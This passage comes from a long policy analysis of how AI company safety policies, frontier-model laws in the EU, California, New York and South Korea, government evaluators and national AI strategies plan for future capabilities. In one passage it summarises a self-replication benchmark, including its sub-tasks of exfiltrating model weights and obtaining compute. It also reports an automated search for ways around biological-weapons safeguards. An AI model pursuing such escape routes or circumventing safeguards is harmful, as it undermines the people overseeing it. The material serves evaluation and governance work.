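| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 43 | Narrowed the meaning of the AI research threshold; guaranteed fewer employees the full Risk Reports | Clarification, partly looser |

Anthropic revised its policy four times after February 2026, about a month apart, but none of the revisions added a threshold for a more advanced capability. They mostly fixed the wording of existing thresholds and adjusted the rules for the company's reports.

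Anthropic has had particular trouble wording its threshold for automated AI research, which it acknowledged "has proven difficult to operationalize". It added the threshold in version 2.0, split it in two in 2.1, rewrote it in 3.0 and revised it again in 3.1 and 3.4. The July revision addressed cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other factors. Anthropic decided that such cases would not meet the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement.

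These changes make Anthropic's reports harder to compare, because a reader must work out whether the thresholds have changed before judging whether the danger has grown. Anthropic revised two thresholds between its first Risk Report, in February 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on changes to the policy.

Several of the changes that loosened the policies removed duties that would have become more demanding as models improved. In version 2.1, for example, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define level 4 early, saying that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the change when the company released Claude Opus 4. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change but linked to a comparison document that discussed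 it.

The pause commitment lasted longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained it, but the next version, nine months later, did not. Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. These points are a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but they also mean that outsiders cannot count on a safeguard for a future model just because a policy includes it.

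Google's framework covers more risks than it did in 2024 but looks no further ahead. It now also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and the risk that a model escapes human control. But the 2026 version no longer has a separate level for models that help experts develop new biological threats. The wording on AI research has also become less forward-looking. In 2024, the lower level applied to a model that "could" significantly accelerate AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It now applies only after Google has used a model to speed up AI development.

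OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to classify. OpenAI looked further ahead by adding the Research Categories, but it also moved persuasion out of the framework and added the clause on competitors with weaker safeguards. The company made automated tests more frequent because its models were already improving quickly.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also kept a list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable, grades its own progress in public, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording and dates of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped.

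| Goal | Original target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
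| Build a prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Outperform the bug bounty programme at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
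| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; expanded |

Anthropic says it met six of the seven goals it had closed by then. The best evidence is for the bug bounty goal. Anthropic compared an automated system with human participants on eight questions, against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

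Ten days before the May deadline for its secure research environment, Anthropic postponed the work by four and a half months so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. It doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist, so the preparation may take longer than the available warning time. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the matching physical security.

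Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's principles 18 days after its target date. It had planned to review a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with those principles, but stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. It had also tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less extensively than it intended. These may be sensible reasons to drop the goal, but dropping it left the October Roadmap without a dated target for preventing misalignment.

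The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the Roadmap as mostly very high-level, with some good details and some aspirational goals on long timelines. The timelines have since shortened. In May, the latest target listed by Anthropic (2026) was 1 July 2027, almost 14 months away. In October that was still the latest target, just over eight months away. The company had by then added two goals, policy proposals on outside evaluators and on the pace of AI development, but these were due in December 2026 and January 2027.

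Parts of the Roadmap are also out of date with the policy. In October, it still described the risk from new biological weapons as damage "far beyond" that of disasters such as COVID-19. The July policy uses a lower threshold of consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The most important date is the one for automated research. In its Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said its systems could plausibly reach that threshold "as soon as early 2027", by which time it expected to have achieved most of its goals. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company announced in a 10 November 2026 filing that it had already met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

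The forecast may still prove accurate, since Anthropic based its decision on future models. But the company had planned its preparations around early 2027, and some were unfinished three weeks before the filing. These included the automated investigations and the central records, which were due more than seven weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's policy lists such records among the measures the company will take at this threshold.

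### A 14-day wait before research use

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model internally for capabilities research, the work of making AI models more powerful. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the wait alongside a pause in the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development.

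*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards a proposed law that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. The law would require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

A capability that doubles every four months grows by only about 8 percent during a two-week delay, and researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The delay is more useful as time for testing. Anthropic's automated search for ways around its biological safeguards could be run several times in two weeks, but a slow laboratory study with human volunteers would take longer.

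## What laws and government evaluators require, and how often

Anthropic writes its own policy, so it could double its test interval and drop its pause commitment, but it cannot change a legal deadline. By December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea had rules for frontier models in force, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

These rules differ greatly in how far ahead they make companies look. If a law names a capability, such as automating AI research, every company has to watch for it, even if its models are far from having it. Other laws name only a harm, such as the death of more than 50 people. Each company must then work out which capabilities could cause that harm, and it may consider only the models it already has. Some laws also let the company decide which harms to consider.

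### Risk tiers and forecasts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change this threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and can also apply the duties to models below it. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

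The Act gives little detail on how to assess systemic risk. Independent experts supplied that detail in a Code of Practice, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

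The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also lists capabilities to consider, including automating AI research, evading human oversight and self-replication, but it doesn't set a threshold for any capability.

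Each company defines risk tiers, another name for capability thresholds. It must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and it must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require. For each of the four risks, at least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do, so when a model reaches the highest tier, the company must define another.

This rule keeps the planning horizon ahead of the models, though possibly by only one tier. Anthropic made much the same promise in 2023, dropped it in March 2025 and signed the Code about four months later. The Code also doesn't specify how far away the next tier must be, so a company could set that tier so close that its next release passes it, or so far away that no model reaches it for years.

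Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. For example, a company whose models are at the second tier for cyberattacks might estimate a 50 percent chance of passing that tier by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by the end of 2028. Companies may use surveys or forecasts produced with other companies, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

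A forecast of this kind is an estimate of warning time, so the duty to make one is the most forward-looking in any of the four sets of rules. But while the full framework goes to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a company's forecasts were accurate.

For a new model, the timetable runs roughly as follows:

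1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass the compute line, which may be before training ends.
2. During development and after release, it runs lighter tests at trigger points of its own choosing, such as a set amount of time or computing power. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the aim as an "always on" safety culture.
3. Before release, it carries out a full assessment of each risk against the tiers and sends the AI Office a Model Report.
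4. It repeats the assessment before a significant update, as the research centre CSET notes, and whenever it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds.
5. It updates the report at least every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable on the market.
6. It reassesses its whole framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate.

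In the yearly reassessment, the company has to consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The Code therefore requires it to look ahead as far as the next review. A company that does this carefully should not find, just before a review, that its framework does not cover the models it is training. If capabilities double every four months, though, it would have to plan for models eight times as capable as its current ones.

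The six-month rule will rarely matter for a company that releases models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with gaps of 75, 111 and 73 days. Each had a successor, with its own report, well before a six-month update was due. The Code also waives the update if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month.

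The Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin for gains in capability after the assessment. This margin serves as a safety buffer, but the Code doesn't specify its size. A regulator who wanted to challenge a company's margin would have to dispute the company's own estimates of how fast its models are improving.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

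The law is about harms. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
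- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that applies its own thresholds could therefore still have to consider smaller catastrophes under California law.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers choose the thresholds, and unlike the EU Code, SB 53 doesn't require any of them to lie beyond current models. A company that planned only for the dangers of its latest release might therefore comply. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

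The intervals in SB 53 are short by legal standards. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it proposes. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

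The quarterly summaries cover a gap in policies such as Google's, which requires a full assessment only before external release. However, the summaries go to officials, and the law sets no level of internal risk at which a company must stop.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York adopted nearly the same rules as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. Lawmakers replaced much of the Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

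New York requires the same yearly review as California but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The original RAISE Act applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The final version uses California's revenue test for the heaviest duties, which makes the law less forward-looking. A start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before it has many customers would have met the cost test immediately. It will not meet the revenue test until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Until then, it has only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

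### How the compute tests age

All the compute tests weaken as training methods improve, because a model of the same ability takes less computing power to train. In Anthropic's example, training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. That last figure is about a ninth of the threshold in the American laws, but still just above the European one.

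The leading companies will remain covered, since they spend more on each generation of models. Companies a few years behind are the most likely to fall outside the laws, and by then they would be able to train models as capable as the ones that prompted those laws.

California's procedure for correcting this is slow. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature must then pass any change. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, discuss the rulemaking power that New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services. That power could let the office add detail without waiting for a new statute. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices affect AI governance across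 the United States and abroad.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems whose training used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree and can change by decree. Companies have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

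For these large systems, South Korea's Act names no dangerous capabilities or catastrophic harms, and it sets no interval for repeating an assessment. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. South Korea can adjust its compute test more easily than California can, but in 2026 its law gave companies little reason to plan for more advanced models than they would have planned for anyway.

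| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with a law in force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; grace period for fines |
| Compute test | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main safety duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
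| What the rules name | Risks and capabilities, but no levels | Harms | Harms | Neither |
| Threshold beyond current models | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Review of the framework | At least every 12 months | At least yearly | At least yearly | No fixed interval |
| Who can change the compute test | Commission | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature; a state office makes detailed rules | Government, by decree |

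### When government evaluators see a model

Officials who rely on company reports learn only about what the company chose to test, so the British and US governments have set up their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

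Neither institute started with the legal power to demand access to a model, so both made agreements with companies. Under the first American agreements, in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. They looked at biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards held up. They published their report four weeks after the release and called the findings preliminary because their time and resources had been limited.

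Companies that have no agreement with an evaluator can still release a model's weights, and the model is then tested only after release. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. By then, the newest of them had been available for about six weeks, including to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

Government evaluators test an existing model when a company offers it to them, so the tests have no fixed schedule. They may never test a model that stays inside the company.

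The British institute also studies abilities that models do not yet have. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. Because nobody could safely test self-replication as a whole, researchers split it into parts, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, and keeping the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each was counted. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

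Results like these give some warning because they show which parts of a dangerous ability models still lack. They don't show how soon models will acquire those parts, or whether a model that has each part could combine them. The institute also publishes trend figures and funds research on alignment and on controlling models that might work against their users.

CAISI's original remit was narrower, as the Commerce Department asked it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which suggests a focus on current models. But by December 2026, the Trump administration was in effect approving advanced models before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The White House's SI Force, which deals with superintelligence, had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

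Evaluators inside a company can avoid some of the delay because they don't have to wait for a release. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. He adds that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also need a shared account of the evidence, and the International AI Safety Report provides one. Around 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produce the report with the backing of about 30 countries. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

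The team published shorter updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025, explaining that AI was changing too quickly for an annual publication. The first update came 259 days after the full report, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow more than fourfold. The team also has to stop adding new research to each edition some time before publishing it.

The report's second edition considers how capabilities might develop up to 2030, which is further ahead than most evaluators look. It doesn't recommend policies or set binding deadlines for governments. Its main use for planning is to give officials in many countries the same evidence for setting their own dates and thresholds.

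### Three bills in the US Congress

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law that set intervals or thresholds for frontier models. The three serious proposals from members of Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since issued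 a revised version, which Obernolte has not joined. It has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a full licensing system, in which a company needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The administration already works roughly this way, so the bill would mainly turn current practice into law. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations for testing.

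The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. This would close the gap left by release-based testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes".

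The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other rule discussed so far addresses the pace of progress.

A speed limit would set a minimum for *d*, the doubling time in the inequality *b* × *d* ≥ *E* + *P*. Without one, companies and regulators have to take *d* as given. If CAISI kept the doubling time at seven months or more, a buffer of 1.3 doublings would again be enough for quarterly tests and six months of preparation. To enforce the limit, CAISI would need a reliable measure of capability growth. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own test for faster progress, which suggests that such a measure would be hard to develop.

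A more immediate problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. The table compares this wait with those in laws that have already passed. The last column uses the average gap of 86 days between the Claude Opus releases of 2025 and early 2026.

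| Law or bill | Time before the main duties start | Growth at a 4-month doubling time | New models at Anthropic's 2025–26 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 3 months from signature | 1.7 times | 1 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 12 months from entry into force | 8 times | 4 |
| RAISE Act | 12 months from signature | 8 times | 4 |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | 18 months from enactment | 23 times | 6 |
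| EU AI Act, fines for these models | 24 months from entry into force | 64 times | 8 |

California could start quickly because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans. A regulator that writes safety standards takes longer because it must first hire specialists and build tests. By then, the standards would apply to models perhaps six releases later than the ones lawmakers had in mind, and a bill that named specific capability levels could be out of date when it took effect. A bill that grants the power to impose limits later is therefore more useful than one that lists them in detail.

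The 18 months may also start late. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. If sponsors reintroduce the SAFE AI Act and the president signs it in mid-2027, most of its measures will begin around the start of 2029.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the yearly reviews in California and New York would continue. Amodei similarly argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

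### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and govern the pace of frontier development more broadly (reported in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 30 November 2026).

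The speed limit would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by 41 percent in 60 days and 68 percent in 90. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by 22 percent in 60 days and 35 percent in 90.

The wait is about as long as the gap between Anthropic's releases. If every release counted as much stronger, researchers would get to use each model at about the time its successor appeared. But some of those releases were small improvements and might not count, so a law would still have to set a threshold for "much stronger".

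*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days in this model, and the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted postpones it by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but not much longer, because researchers can keep working with the best one already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

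Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide that much time. They didn't need the 90-day case to conclude this, because extending a straight line through their two results gives a delay of about 184 days, or half a year. All these figures depend on a simulation of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, but the reason the delay is small doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

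Adding up the waits gives a more generous answer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a period of rapid self-improvement that runs through six more generations of Claude, and calls the 14-day wait far too short. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. But research would have to stop completely during each wait to be delayed that much.

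As with the 14-day wait, the main benefit may be time for testing. In 60 to 90 days, embedded evaluators could examine a model before it had influenced its successor, and a three-month laboratory study could just about finish. Amodei's proposal would set a fixed minimum evaluation period, which no law in force does.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out the AI Futures Project's broader disagreement with Amodei. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so an American law alone would probably not be enough. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

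## The target years in national AI strategies

Governments also publish national AI strategies, which typically set out how much computing power, how many trained workers and how many AI users the country should have by a certain year, usually 2030. These strategies put no duties on AI companies.

A government can set targets many years ahead in its AI strategy while hardly considering how AI capabilities will change by then. For example, a strategy written in 2026 may include plans for data centres in 2040 but describe only the AI systems available at the time of writing.

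### Computing power by 2030

Britain's strategy is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. The plan's 50 recommendations include a 10-year investment commitment for infrastructure, according to BCS, the professional body for information technology. The plan also recommends expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, at least 20-fold by 2030. The government accepted this in its response to the plan, calling the expansion critical "if the UK is to keep pace".

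According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* infographic (2026), Britain's capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.) Meeting that target would mean doubling capacity about every 14 months. But according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the performance of the world's leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020. At that pace it would grow 64-fold between 2025 and 2030, so even if Britain met its target, its capacity relative to the leading clusters would fall to less than a third of its 2025 level.

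Clifford expected AI systems that can plan and act towards an objective to arrive very soon. He thought that if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years, AI would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. This forecast is about how much AI will matter and doesn't specify what it will be able to do, but it covers most of the period up to the 2030 target.

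The European Union has several overlapping plans. The European Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025 aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The newest document is a blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented on 30 November 2026. *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (The News International, 2026) describes it as a non-binding roadmap. Its target is for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (Cuomo, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*, 2026). Snabe also wants key sectors to adopt industrial AI by that year, and to move from research to implementation in months instead of years. These sectors include health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

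A target set as a share of the world's capacity is more demanding than a fixed one, such as Britain's 420 exaFLOPs, because the capacity needed to meet it grows whenever other countries build more. If the world's total grew tenfold by 2030, Europe would need ten times its current capacity just to keep its current share.

Snabe's timeline doesn't match the 2030 date very well. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between late 2027 and mid-2028, roughly two to three years before the end of 2030. The two dates can be consistent if Europe has to place its orders and start building by 2028 to have the capacity by 2030, but in that case officials need to plan around the earlier date.

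Eleven weeks before the blueprint, a group outside the EU institutions had proposed the same 15 percent target for 2030 in an unofficial plan called a Transformative AI Strategy for Europe. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group, which included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, thought Europe had one year to act. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the plan starts from a very advanced technology.

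India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years and a main hardware goal of at least 10,000 AI chips. By the end of 2025, less than two years into the plan, the country had about 38,000, almost four times the goal.

### A list of actions in the United States

The American strategy has no comparable target year. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mainly a list of tasks for federal agencies. The law firm Katten counted more than 90 actions, which the administration meant to take in the "coming weeks and months". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

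President Trump wrote at the front of the plan that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", but gave no date for them. The White House did make some provision for more dangerous models by recommending research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, as well as government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

American policy then changed faster than anyone setting a five-year target could have anticipated. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December 2026 the same administration was in effect approving advanced models before release, which went well beyond anything in the July 2025 plan. Without a distant target, the government had less to revise, but companies and other countries had less idea of what was coming.

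### Adoption targets in China

China's "AI Plus" initiative dates from August 2025 and has three deadlines. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives them as follows:

- by 2027, more than 70 percent penetration of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents, and deeper use of AI in six areas, from science to public administration
- by 2030, more than 90 percent penetration
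- by 2035, a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society"

The 2030 deadline falls at the end of China's current five-year plan, which began in 2026. By 2030, the intelligent economy should be "a major growth pole" in the country's development, in the translation CSET published.

These targets measure how many people and organisations use AI, without specifying what the AI must be able to do. An agent that books train tickets and an agent that runs a research laboratory would both count towards the 90 percent, so China could meet the target with the agents of 2025 or with far more powerful ones. The two outcomes would need very different policies on jobs and safety.

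The South China Morning Post observed that the directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking). The safety risks the directive mentions are also those of existing systems, such as made-up answers, discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain.

### Japan's yearly rewrite

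Japan revises its strategy more often than the other countries. The cabinet adopted the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December 2025 and replaced it 203 days later with *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The government said the situation had "once again changed significantly" after six months. It will revise the plan as needed, "in principle annually", and its *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) confirms yearly updates "for the foreseeable future".

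AI agents had arrived by the time of the second plan. In it, the government describes AI as evolving from a tool that drafts documents into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution". It adds that "AI creating AI" has become possible now that AI can write code. Both statements are about the present, and the plan has no forecast of what AI will do in 2030 or any later year.

Most of Japan's goals have no date either. A draft of the first plan aimed for half the population to use AI, and eventually 80 percent, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025). The second plan calls for almost all citizens to use AI routinely, with benchmarks to be set later.

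The exception is a footnote citing projections that public and private investment in AI for particular industries, AI-controlled machines and semiconductors would total about 102 trillion yen by fiscal year 2040. If the government keeps to its yearly schedule, it will have rewritten the plan about 14 times before then.

On safety, the Japanese government's plan mainly addresses cyberattacks in which an AI agent finds weaknesses, builds an attack and revises it without human help. The government will use frontier models to search its critical systems for flaws, and will expand Japan's AI Safety Institute so that it can evaluate such models itself. The plan also mentions large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, but doesn't discuss AI systems that deliberately resist human control.

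### Distant dates and present-day AI

| Strategy | Target years | Main goals | Review or follow-up | Assumption about AI at the target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | More than 90 federal actions | None fixed | None |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | 2030; 10-year investment commitment | 420 exaFLOPs of public computing power | Progress summary after one year | Dominant in the economy and national security by 2029 |
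| EU industrial AI blueprint, November 2026 | 2030 | 15 percent of world computing capacity; adoption in key sectors | Presented as an initial report | None in the headline goals |
| China's AI Plus, August 2025 | 2027, 2030, 2035 | 70, then 90 percent penetration of terminals and agents | Three stages | Agents in wide use, with no level of ability |
| Japan's second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 | 2040 for investment projections | Near-universal use; domestic AI industry | Yearly in principle | None; describes the agents of 2026 |
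| IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | Five-year budget | At least 10,000 AI chips | None fixed | None attached to the goals |

China's and Japan's strategies have the most distant target dates, and both describe AI much as it was at the time of writing. Britain is a partial exception because of Clifford's forecast for 2029. The United States' plan has provisions for more dangerous models but no distant dates.

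Japan reviews its plan often, which partly makes up for the plan's lack of foresight. If a capability doubles every four months, it grew about threefold between the first and second plans, so the second was already a response to quite different systems. Still, a government that only describes current AI will always be reacting. It could notice autonomous cyberattacks within a year of their appearance and still be too late if the defence takes two years to build.

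### How Britain built its scenarios for 2030

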